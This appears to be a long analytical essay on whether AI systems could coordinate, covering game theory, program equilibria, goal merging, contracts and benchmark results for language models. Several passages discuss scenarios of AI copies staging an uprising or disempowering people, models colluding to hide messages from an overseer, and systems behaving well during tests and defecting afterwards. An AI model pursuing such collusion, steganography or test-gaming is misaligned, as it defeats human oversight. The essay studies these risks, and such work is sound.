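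Working around the problem is more promising, because people have done it with arrangements like Törbel's grazing rules and the Montreal Protocol. Intelligent systems might design such arrangements without generations of trial and error. However, the fishers of Mawelle understood their problem well but still failed because they couldn't enforce a limit. Intelligence also helps cheats, and nobody knows whether AI systems will improve faster at detecting deception than at deceiving.

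Another argument is that AI systems might coordinate better than people because their abilities could be more even. People's understanding varies greatly, and public policy is worse than the best available ideas partly because most people don't understand economics. A population of AI systems could all be about as capable as the best human researchers, which might help them identify good equilibria together. This would matter most where people fail because they can't agree on what the problem is, as happened with water users in the Mojave area. It might also help in games like van Huyck's, where one cautious player lowered the outcome for the whole group. But if every system were as cautious as that player, the group would start with a poor outcome. Equal ability also doesn't solve a social dilemma by itself, since the ten fishers who ruined their own bay were identical.

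Human psychology can also help people coordinate. In the common-pool experiments, people kept promises that are worthless under standard theory, and their groups did better as a result. AI agents might lack this habit, but they might also have learned it from human writing, or their developers might train them to have it. So the obstacles to coordination seem to come from the situation, but how often the players overcome them depends on what the players are like.

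The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expects AI systems to continue a historical trend towards better coordination. He thinks people are still nowhere near as good at coordinating as it is possible to be, but have got better at it over time. For example, a band of hunter-gatherers who raided a farming village could face professional soldiers whom thousands of farmers had worked for years to equip.

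One possible reason is that groups that coordinate better also face harder problems, because their world is bigger and more complicated. Farming societies and modern states coordinated well enough to defeat weaker groups, but they never achieved lasting peace among themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about AI systems that learn to solve human cooperation problems. These systems could still have conflicts of their own, just as adults who can stop children from fighting still have conflicts with each other.

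### Are AI systems too different to agree?

In some respects, AI systems could find it harder than people to coordinate. A person has one body, which makes it hard to stay anonymous or to hide from a government. Törbel's official could fine a villager because the villager's house and cows were in the village. A program that can copy itself to computers elsewhere may be able to break an agreement and avoid any penalty. This is less of a concern for a system that runs only on its developer's own machines, because the developer can find it and switch it off.

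AI systems may also have a wider range of goals and ways of thinking than people, who share a biology. AI systems would then have less common ground and find it harder to predict each other. Some people expect the opposite, because developers train their systems in similar ways. The sceptic in the 2023 discussion answered that people are even more alike than AI systems and still fail to coordinate.

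Developers are trying to make agents better at coordinating because agents that work well in large groups are valuable. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, staff at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that OpenAI trains its models to work under the direction of other agents. They assumed that OpenAI rewards each agent for its team's performance, and warned that this might lead agents to coordinate in ways that nobody has authorised. It is less clear that this training would help them coordinate with a rival company's agents, which have learned to work in other teams.

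*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that differences between developers would eventually stop mattering, because some methods of reasoning are better than others and superintelligent systems would all arrive at the same ones. Each system could then predict the others from its own conclusions, so they could make deals without exchanging messages.

If this is right, it would remove the doubt that makes a stag hunt difficult, but it would not settle how to divide the gains. Suppose two systems can share 100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Splits of 60–40 and 40–60 are both equilibria. A system that predicts the other will demand 60 should settle for 40, but it would prefer that the other predict a demand of 60 from it. Two identical systems might both settle on 50. If one has more computing power,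 or loses less when talks fail, they can disagree about what is fair even if they reason equally well.

### Billions of copies of one person

Kokotajlo illustrated the case for similarity with a thought experiment about identical copies. Suppose that developers, instead of building chatbots, had scanned the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann and were running billions of copies of him on servers around the world. The copies do all kinds of work for people. Then various copies decide it would be better if they were in charge. Kokotajlo asked the sceptic what would happen next, and said he wasn't sure himself.

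The sceptic replied that the copies would not decide anything as a group, because cooperating is not trivial even with a near-copy of yourself. Most would end up working with some group of people, probably the one that had created them or the one they worked with most closely.

Whether the copies coordinate depends largely on what they want. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents with matching goals can still be opponents, for example if both want the same prize and only one can win it. Billions of copies would be rivals if each wanted to run the world itself, but they would be on the same side if they all wanted the world to be run well and agreed on what that means.

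The copies do have one clear advantage, which is correlated choice. Their choices tend to match because they share a design and a past. Suppose an uprising needs a hundred copies, each of whom is 95 per cent likely to join:

- If they choose independently, a copy who joins has a 0.6 per cent chance that the other 99 will join too.
- If they always choose alike, he can be certain of it.
- If they choose alike nine times in ten and independently the rest of the time, the chance is still about 90 per cent.

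Matching choices could also keep all the copies at work, because a cautious man's copies would all be cautious. Whether similarity helps them reach the better outcome depends on how they reason. If each copy thinks his choice can't affect what the others do, he should join only if he already expects them to. If he instead treats his choice as evidence of theirs, he would compare everyone joining with everyone staying at work, and join if he preferred the first.

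The two ways of reasoning differ more sharply in a prisoner's dilemma. With Skyrms's numbers, a player who takes the other's choice as given will defect even against an exact copy, and both get 1. Players who treat their own choice as evidence of what their copy will do cooperate and get 2 each. Philosophers call the theory behind this reasoning evidential decision theory, and Hammond and colleagues note that researchers have begun to study it in AI agents. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational, so we can't assume that capable AI systems would adopt it.

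The sceptic's answer is most convincing about how the copies grow apart after they start work. If one spends years in a hospital and another in a bank, they come to know different things and care about different people. A copy who favours an uprising has to guess how many others agree, and asking is dangerous. Copies of a current language model have less time to grow apart, since they usually begin each task from the same state. They would probably coordinate more easily than strangers, but they would still need a reason to settle on the same plan, and their users may have given them opposing instructions.

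### How many players, and who enforces the deal?

If copies can act together, the difficulty of coordination would depend much less on how many AI systems exist than on how many decide independently. A million agents from five developers would be five players if each developer's agents acted as one, and a million if every agent decided independently. The earlier models of hunters and fishers show how much the number of players matters.

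| Independent players | Chance that all the others join a stag hunt, if each is 95 per cent reliable | Share of the possible return they keep from a common pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 89% |
| 5 | 81% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 0.0004% |

With the hunters' original payoffs, five blocs would hunt the stag, since 81 per cent is above the three quarters they need. The premise about large numbers is therefore much weaker if AI systems form blocs, although in a social dilemma five blocs would still waste almost half of what they could get from a shared resource. Blocs might also form around users instead of developers. For example, two copies of one model have opposite aims if one bargains for a buyer and the other for the seller.

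The lack of a common enforcer is a harder problem, and more intelligence doesn't solve it. Suppose that system A would win a fight against system B nine times in ten, and that fighting would badly damage both. They could avoid the damage by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over on any number from one to nine. But if A loses the roll, it has as much reason to fight as before. If nobody can stop A from fighting, agreeing to roll cuts B's chance of survival from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, because B would have to win both the roll and the fight. B therefore has good reason to refuse, even though both systems understand the situation perfectly.

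Human courts can supply some of the missing enforcement. If an AI agent breaks a contract it signed for a company, a judge can make the company pay, provided the law treats the contract as valid. But courts wouldn't enforce an agreement between AI systems to act against people's interests, just as members of a human cartel can't sue each other for breaking a secret deal. Cartels do sometimes last, because their members expect to keep doing business with each other.

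### How much coordination would it take to disempower people?

AI systems might overpower people even if they coordinate too poorly to conspire. Kokotajlo doubts that much coordination would be necessary, and points out that the Spanish conquistadors fought each other while they were conquering the Americas. Spain ended up ruling both Mexico and Peru despite this infighting. In 1520 Hernán Cortés interrupted his campaign in Mexico to fight a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro went to war with his former partner, Diego de Almagro, whose supporters later murdered Pizarro.

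AI systems could be bad at coordinating on a global scale and still be dangerous, as long as the dangerous project doesn't need most of them. Suppose each of a hundred hunters has an independent 20 per cent chance of joining a stag hunt. A hunt that needs all of them will almost certainly fail, but one that needs any ten will succeed more than 99 times in a hundred.

People opposing AI systems have to coordinate too. Cortés had thousands of local allies with their own grievances against the Aztecs. A company or government that profits from its AI systems may likewise be slow to join others in restricting them. Kokotajlo thinks rival AI systems might each keep human supporters for a time, but would need them less as the systems became more powerful, and would eventually leave them out of any deal the systems made with each other.

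The conquistadors came from outside, whereas people build AI systems and put each to work for a particular owner. Kokotajlo answered this objection to the comparison with an imaginary island in the Atlantic that European ships can't attack. The islanders hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen, and their religion forbids them to learn how European technology works. Over three centuries, the Europeans come to outnumber the islanders a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. He finds it very implausible that the islanders would still be in control.

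The story is a good argument that starting out as servants would not be enough to keep the newcomers obedient. But it assumes that the Europeans see themselves as one group with interests opposed to the islanders', and whether AI systems would see themselves that way is disputed. If developers succeed in giving the systems their users' goals, the systems would have less reason to side with each other. The sceptic of 2023 agreed that people could lose power even to AI systems that coordinate badly. His question was why so many people expected them to coordinate well.

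Others think people would have time to react. AI systems' ability to coordinate will probably grow slowly and vary between systems, so people could see power gradually becoming concentrated and pull back before the harm became too great. But they would have to agree to do so, and gradual change can make that harder because, like the students who didn't know the threshold, they would have no clear point at which to stop.

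### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Coordination among AI systems can be good or bad, depending on what they coordinate on. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure, based on the agents' goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | Do people want them to cooperate? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | Yes | Two cars swerve to the same side |
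| Conflict | Partly opposed | Yes | Agents use up a shared resource |
| Collusion | Partly opposed or the same | No | Rival sellers keep prices high |

To test for miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on rules under which they move left. Each rule was sensible on its own, but the two were incompatible, and the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without this training failed in only 2 of 40.

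These were old models, and they had no chance to agree on a side first. Agents with the same goal can solve such problems easily if they can talk. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since none has a reason to lie or do anything else. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication takes too many resources.

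Conflict, in the broad sense used here, is any case in which agents with partly different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for others. It includes wars and much smaller failures. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later where to eat. If everyone's assistant did this, nobody could find a table and the restaurants would stand half empty.

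In one experiment, AI agents controlled eight simulated states. All five language models tested escalated in some form, even when peaceful options were available. This suggests that agents won't always choose peace when they can, although we can't infer from a simulation how often they would escalate if governments relied on them.

The classic example of collusion is a secret agreement between companies to keep prices high. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using algorithms that adjust prices to market conditions and competitors' prices. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, the algorithms raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. The lower overall figure fits the idea that coordination gets harder with more players. Still, simple algorithms with different owners seem to have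 learned to keep prices high without anyone enforcing an agreement, which counts against the view that rival AI systems can't coordinate.

Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and these would not work if the two colluded. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model had to hide a message in ordinary-looking text, so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time and the older GPT-3.5 18 per cent. The experimenters had told the models to do this, so they measured the models' ability and did not test whether models would use it unprompted.

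If AI systems would indeed coordinate poorly, they would be less likely to collude but more likely to come into conflict. Hammond and colleagues think both problems could get worse as AI systems become more capable, because in each case the agents' goals are at odds with what people want. An agent that gets better at pursuing its user's interests also gets better at taking more than its share, and at noticing when a rival would rather keep prices high than compete.

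AI systems that serve their users faithfully can still come into conflict, because users want different things. Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, warns that bargaining between powerful AI systems could fail catastrophically even if developers had aligned all of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, adds that systems that can make credible commitments might lock in incompatible demands. Torges thinks developers can't safely leave this problem to the systems and are better placed to solve it themselves. But developers would have to act together, because a company may fear that if it makes its agents quicker to compromise, rivals' agents will exploit them.

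## Could AI systems make commitments that people cannot?

A company would have less reason to fear that rivals would exploit its agents if those agents could check what the rivals' agents were going to do. People can rarely check each other's intentions. A hunter can promise to keep his post, but he can't show his partner the thinking behind the promise. AI systems are programs, and one program can read another. Some writers think AI systems could also merge their goals or rely on being copies of each other. Like people, they could use contracts and mediators too.

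### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other player's program as input and then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. The best-known program for this game cooperates if the other program's code is the same as its own, and otherwise defects. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the economist Preston McAfee had described it by 1984.

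With Skyrms's payoffs, where joint cooperation brings each player 2 and joint defection 1, it works like this:

1. Both players submit the program. Each program compares the other's text with its own, finds no difference and cooperates. Each player gets 2.
2. Suppose one player submits a program that always defects instead, hoping for 3. The other player's program finds that the texts differ and defects too, so the first player gets 1.
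3. Any other replacement meets the same response, because even one changed character counts as a difference. Its owner gets 1 if it defects and 0 if it cooperates, so neither player wants to switch.

A player gains by defecting in the ordinary dilemma because the other player's move stays the same, but in the program game, a player who changes his program also changes the other player's move.

To make the comparison, a program needs access to its own code. It can't contain a full copy of itself, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives two solutions. The rules of the game can give each program access to its own code, or programmers can write quines, which are programs that reproduce their own code.

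The same idea removes the risk from a stag hunt. Suppose a program hunts stag if the other player's program is identical and hunts hare otherwise. In the two-hunter game, it earns 4 in the first case and 3 in the second. It never earns 0, so a player can submit it without trusting anyone.

But the program cooperates only with exact copies of itself. If two companies write programs that differ only in the name of one variable, both programs defect.

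### Can different programs cooperate?

Mihály Bárász and co-authors developed a sturdier approach at a 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The programs in their paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), try to prove mathematically what their opponent will do. Andrew Critch and two colleagues later studied programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length. One of these, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. Since the proof system proves only true statements, no program can trick DupocBot into cooperating and then defect.

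It is less obvious what happens when DupocBot meets a copy of itself. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to go round in a circle. Critch and his colleagues showed that both cooperate, using a result in logic called Löb's theorem:

1. Take the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".
2. If this statement has a short enough proof, DupocBot will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. So if the statement is provable, it is true.
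3. Löb's theorem says that if a proof system can establish "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof therefore exists. If the programs search far enough, both find it and cooperate.

DupocBot also cooperates with some programs whose text is quite different from its own. A program called CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This sounds more trusting, but Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, found that it does badly. With Skyrms's payoffs, their results are:

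| | Other submits DupocBot | Other submits CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| CupodBot | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Two CupodBots defect against each other for the same reason that two DupocBots cooperate. If a short proof existed that CupodBot defects against its copy, CupodBot would find it and defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, so by symmetry they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector.

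Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that, instead of using proofs, a program could simulate its opponent's program and copy the resulting move. If both programs do this, however, each simulation contains another simulation and they never finish. Oesterheld's program therefore cooperates without running a simulation in a small share of cases, say one in twenty. Sooner or later one of the simulated programs does this, which ends the chain, and each program before it copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. An opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, or 1.1 on average, whereas it would have got 2 by cooperating.

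### Which program should a player submit?

These programs make cooperation an equilibrium, but other equilibria remain. If both players submit a program that always defects, neither gains by switching. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every pure equilibrium of the original game survives in this way.

Leaving the bad equilibrium is safer here than in a stag hunt, though. A player who submits the program that cooperates only with its copies gets 1 against a program that always defects, the same as he would get by defecting.

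Players who can read each other's code can enforce a deal, but they still have to agree on one. If two companies each have a different program that cooperates only with its own copies, they get 2 each by both submitting the same one and 1 each otherwise. They can easily solve this by talking, since neither has a reason to lie. Agreeing is harder when the programs favour different companies. One company could submit a program that defects a quarter of the time against a partner that always cooperates, and every time against anything else. If the other company accepts, the first averages 2.25 and the second 1.5. Both do better than with joint defection, so this is an equilibrium, and so is the arrangement with the roles reversed. If each company insists on its own arrangement, both get 1.

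Duclaux and colleagues also examined which equilibrium a population of programs would reach over time. With eight programs, they found equilibria with full cooperation, equilibria with full defection, and one in which both sides cooperated 61 per cent of the time. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Starting from random proportions of the eight programs, every population ended in full cooperation. With ten programs instead of eight, 97.5 per cent did.

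This suggests that trial and error can lead programs to the better equilibrium. But the result depends on which programs the researchers included, and two companies negotiating one important deal may not get many attempts.

### What if nobody can read the code?

The programs in these models are a few lines long, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do. Even for short programs, Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines of machine-checked mathematics to formalise the theory and its results. AI agents wrote most of them in about two months, so such proofs may become easier to produce.

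Companies also have good reasons not to show rivals their models. Rivals who did inspect a model would still have to verify that it was the one that would act. Duclaux and colleagues prove that this check is essential. If each player can always substitute a program that looks the same to the other side but makes a different move, the only pure equilibria are those of the original game, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect. Testing a system's behaviour has a similar weakness, because a system that can recognise a test can cooperate during it and defect afterwards.

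Partial information can still help programs cooperate. In the simulations, cooperation mostly rose as programs were able to learn more about each other. The researchers see this partly as a danger, because it may also help AI systems collude when they are supposed to check one another.

One way around the difficulty of reading a model is to have it write a short program that acts for it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing whether language models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. When they replaced every name with a meaningless string, its accuracy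 was still 84 per cent, so it was mostly following the programs' logic.

Accuracy of 88 per cent might be good enough for a deal between two agents, but not for a large group. If an agent has to judge nine partners, and each judgement is independently right 88 per cent of the time, it will be right about all nine only about 32 per cent of the time. Later models are probably better at this, but the strategies in the test were not written to fool the reader.

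Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the Kimi K2 model write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some were told to avoid deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to maximise their points. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on what had happened before. The researchers also calculated which type of agent would spread if higher-scoring types became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest cooperators was stable, but so was a population of deceivers. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the agents told only to maximise points took over. Being able to read code therefore didn't reliably drive out deception.

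### Could AI systems merge their goals?

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, suggested that AI systems might coordinate far more easily than people by combining their goals. Two systems could each replace their goals with a compromise, in a way that the other could verify. Or they could jointly build a successor with the compromise goal and hand it all their resources. Parents who have a child together do something a little like this, but usually keep control of their resources for as long as they can.

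Dai was responding partly to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people should care more about whether future AI systems obey the law than about whether they share human values. If AI systems need laws to keep the peace among themselves, the same laws might protect people's property. Dai objected that systems that could merge would not need such laws.

Hanson found it implausible that AI would be vastly better at coordination. He had written elsewhere that even agents with perfectly matching values may coordinate poorly, because many other factors matter. The games from earlier show how this can happen. Suppose both players care only about their combined payoff:

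- In the prisoner's dilemma, the total is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each player should cooperate whatever the other does, so the dilemma is gone.
- In the stag hunt, the total is 8 if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare and 3 if they choose differently. A hunter who expects his partner to hunt hare should still hunt hare, so both equilibria remain.

Sharing a goal makes hunting the stag less risky. A hunter needs to be only 37.5 per cent sure that his partner will join him, instead of 75 per cent. But a large group can still fail to coordinate. If a hundred hunters with a shared goal must all take part, each should join only if there is at least a 0.75 per cent chance that the other 99 will. If each of the others is independently 95 per cent likely to join, the chance that all 99 will is about 0.6 per cent, which is too low.

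This supports Hanson's point about values but doesn't fully answer Dai, whose proposal goes further than shared values. If the systems hand control to a single successor, that successor has nobody to coordinate with. Dai also replied that most of the effort real-world coordination takes seems to be due to differences in values. Large companies, for example, waste effort on monitoring employees and on internal rivalries. More generally, he argued that developers can try out many more kinds of minds than evolution could, and will favour those that coordinate well because they are more competitive.

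One critic answered that cooperation isn't always an advantage, since a free rider can benefit without contributing. Dai said he meant cooperation with some way of ensuring it is mutual. His argument thus depends on each system being able to verify what the others are doing.

Another critic doubted that AI systems would have goals they could combine, because a neural network's goals may be spread through the network in a form that nobody can write down. Dai thought that systems might not have to write them down. They could find the parts of each network that encode its goals and have the successor pursue a weighted average of those parts' outputs. He expected systems that could separate out their goals to outcompete any that couldn't. This assumes that having separable goals wouldn't make a system much less capable, which is still a guess.

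The systems would also have to agree on the weights. If one system scores outcomes from 0 to 10 and another from 0 to 1,000, adding the scores favours the second, although the size of the scale doesn't measure how much either system has at stake. Even with agreed weights, the successor might put all its resources into whichever goal is easier to achieve. Critch also showed that an efficient compromise between systems that predict different futures would gradually give more weight to the one whose predictions turn out better. Each system may accept this because it expects to be right, but one of them will end up with less weight.

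Dai also noticed a problem for safety. A system that people can switch off or change may be unable to merge with one that they can't control in the same way. A developer that keeps its AI under human control might therefore put that AI at a disadvantage.

### Can copies rely on being alike?

Copies of one model might cooperate without an agreement, because their choices tend to match. Suppose a hunter's partner makes the same choice as he does with probability *c* and otherwise hunts hare. Hunting stag then brings 4 with probability *c* and nothing otherwise, or 4*c* on average. Hunting hare always brings 3, so hunting stag is better on average if *c* is above 3/4.

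This is the same threshold as in the original game, but here the hunter has to be three quarters sure that his partner will do whatever he does, not that his partner will hunt stag.

As with the copies of von Neumann, whether he should use this calculation depends on how he reasons about his own choice. Suppose *c* is 0.9 and, before deciding, he thinks hunters like him are equally likely to go for either animal.

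- If he treats his choice as evidence of his partner's, he expects 3.6 from the stag and 3 from the hare. He hunts stag.
- If he counts only the effects of his choice, he reasons that his partner decides separately and that he can't change the outcome of that decision. The chance that his partner hunts stag is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. He expects 1.8 from the stag and hunts hare.

The second hunter would hunt stag only if he were at least 83 per cent sure that hunters like him do so. He therefore still needs to trust other hunters, even those who are like him. Two exact copies who reason this way can both hunt hare if each expects hunters like himself to be cautious.

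In the prisoner's dilemma, the two ways of reasoning can also disagree when the players are not exact copies. If the other player makes the same move with probability *c* and the opposite move otherwise, a player who treats his choice as evidence should cooperate when *c* is above 3/4. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, the philosophical debate has mostly been about exact copies and has dealt only informally with opponents that are merely similar.

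The disagreement disappears if the partner matches an agent's choice because it has read or simulated the agent's program. The agent's choice then affects what the partner does, so both ways of reasoning recommend cooperating when the match is reliable enough. But many agents will know only that they run on models from the same company, and may have little idea how often their choices match. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate with agents like itself also has a reason to exaggerate how similar they are.

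### Contracts and mediators

AI systems could also use methods that people have long used. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods by having six language models play four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, were told to get as many points as possible.

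The researchers tested four methods:

- Repetition. The same players met again with a probability of 80 per cent after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- Reputation. Players met new partners and could see how each partner had behaved before. In one version, they also saw how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation. Players could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they knew. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both used it, and defect for a player who used it alone.
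- Contracts. Players could agree to payments that depended on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 2, defecting brings 1 and cooperating 2, whatever the other player does.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. The mediator in the example works much like the programs that cooperate only with their copies, in that it defects against any player who refuses to use it. But players don't need to read each other's code as long as they all trust the mediator.

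The table gives the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, where 0 per cent means that everyone defected and 100 per cent that everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more, which the researchers couldn't calculate for reputation.

| Method | All six models equally common | After users switch to higher earners |
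|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without any of these methods, the newer models nearly always defected, including against copies of themselves. Similar systems can therefore make the same choice and both do worse than if they had cooperated. The prompts didn't identify the other player, so the models might have acted differently if they had known they were facing a copy.

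In theory, all the methods can sustain full cooperation, so Tewolde and colleagues were surprised that the results differed so much. Repetition worked much better with two players than with three, achieving 77 per cent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma but only 33 per cent in a game in which three players paid into a common fund. Contracts achieved 88 per cent in the three-player game. Reputation may have failed partly because of how the models responded to a partner's record. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and defected at least 80 per cent of the time against one who had defected.

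Mediators and contracts worked well partly because the whole group needed only one good proposal. GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to use the mediator that the group had chosen, which explains much of mediation's lower score. In the simulation, such models became rare, and mediation did as well as contracts.

Tewolde and colleagues also tried the methods in a stag hunt, where contracts helped least. Contracts raised the average score from 3.7 points to 4.3, while the other methods raised it to between 4.7 and 5. This makes sense if players in a stag hunt mainly need a reason to trust each other, since a contract adds payments that weaker models may find hard to work out.

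None of these methods removes the bad equilibrium. If everyone expects the others to reject every contract and defect, nobody gains by doing otherwise. The experiment also provided enforcement that agents across the world may lack. The mediator always followed its rules, and players who accepted a contract couldn't refuse to pay. The results therefore show that language models can use an enforcer well, but they don't show that the models could create one.

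### What contracts leave out

A contract can only reward or punish what someone can check. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) describe two firms whose AI agents develop software together. A contract can stop an agent from contributing nothing, but if nobody can measure how hard the agents try, both may do the minimum. The researchers prove that when a contract can't distinguish between situations that call for different actions, self-interested agents will on average fall short of the best result, however well the rules are designed.

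The conclusion follows quite directly from the proof's assumption that, in some of these situations, no available rules make the best result an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues accept that the conclusion would not hold if a contract could cover everything or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome, but they consider such contracts unrealistic.

One proposed solution is to build agents that care about each other's results. In Skyrms's prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. An agent that values the other's points more than half as much as its own will cooperate without a contract. This requires much less than merging the agents' goals, and developers could in principle train agents to care this much.

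Selfish agents could exploit agents like these, so Huang and colleagues call for ways to certify to other agents that an agent is cooperative. Such a certificate would have to describe how the agent behaves when nobody is testing it, which is hard to establish for a language model.

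## Do AI agents coordinate in stag hunts and similar games?

AI agents would need certificates and contracts less if they coordinated well without them. Researchers have tested language models in games that each leave out some of the usual obstacles, which helps to show which obstacles cause coordination to fail. Most of the tested models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

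### Stag hunts told as stories

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 stories in which two decision-makers face the payoffs of a known game, and 317 of them are stag hunts. The researchers started from a public catalogue of AI risks. They had GPT-5.1 pick out the risks that depend on what several parties do and write stories based on them, then discarded the stories that didn't fit.

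Fifteen models then advised the decision-makers. Each model read a story from one side's perspective and recommended an action, and separately did the same for the other side. The two sides couldn't talk, and the model wasn't told who was advising the other side. Under these conditions, the main obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt is doubt about what the other side will do.

The first three columns of figures show what the models recommended in the stories. The last column shows how often they chose stag for both sides when they saw only a table of payoffs, with the options labelled "Action A" and "Action B".

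| Model | Both stag | Both hare | One of each, or an unreadable answer | Both stag, payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 3% | 12% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 85% | 2% | 13% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% | 8% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 9% | 12% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 8% | 20% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 10% | 18% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% | 19% | 11% | 90% |
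| GPT-5 Nano | 64% | 6% | 30% | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 21% | 24% | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39% | 33% | 28% | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 38% | 11% | 51% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 42% | 27% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 33% | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 30% | 44% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 49% | 31% | 37% |
| Average | 57% | 19% | 24% | 48% |

A model's success in the stories was only weakly related to its general ability. Both sides hunted the stag in 31 per cent of the stories with GPT-5.2, from late 2025, and in 72 per cent with GPT-4o, from 2024.

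The models also failed in different ways. Grok 4.1 Fast most often recommended hare to both sides, while DeepSeek V3.2 more often gave the two sides different advice, which leaves one hunter hunting stag alone. These differences affect whether copies of a model can rely on being alike. When Claude Opus 4.5 recommends stag to one side, it recommends stag to the other about 93 per cent of the time, compared with only about 54 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2. With the payoffs of the two-hunter game, a hunter needs to be 75 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag, so relying on a copy would be worthwhile for Claude Opus 4.5 but not for DeepSeek V3.2.

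Chance doesn't seem to explain most of this disagreement between copies. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of stories from all the games, 92 per cent of the results matched the most common one for that story. The models probably gave different advice because the same situation looks different from each side.

The last column suggests that some models responded more to the stories than to the payoffs. Llama 3.3 70B hunted stag on both sides in 84 per cent of the stories but in only 22 per cent of the games shown as bare payoff tables. The small Llama 3.2 3B fell to 1 per cent without the stories, but it also failed every time in a game where one option is best for everybody, so it was apparently picking a label regardless of the payoffs. The two Claude models hunted stag more often without the stories.

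The stories made an even bigger difference in the prisoner's dilemma. In one, two defence ministers each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended cooperation to both sides in 98 per cent of these stories and in none of the bare payoff tables. The result for the tables fits the *CoopEval* experiment, in which the newer models nearly always defected when given only payoffs. A model's behaviour in an abstract game may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it would give a minister, and vice versa.

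It is hard to say whether these models trust each other more than people do. In experiments with the two-hunter game, 60 per cent of people chose stag in the first round. In other stag hunts, the share choosing stag at the end ranged from 9 to 97 per cent, depending on the payoffs. The payoffs in the stories also vary, and the models receive them as descriptions, so there is no single threshold to compare.

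### When being alike gets in the way

The stories also include 141 versions of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to choose the same option but each has a different favourite. For example, two companies might both want a common technical standard, but each would prefer its own.

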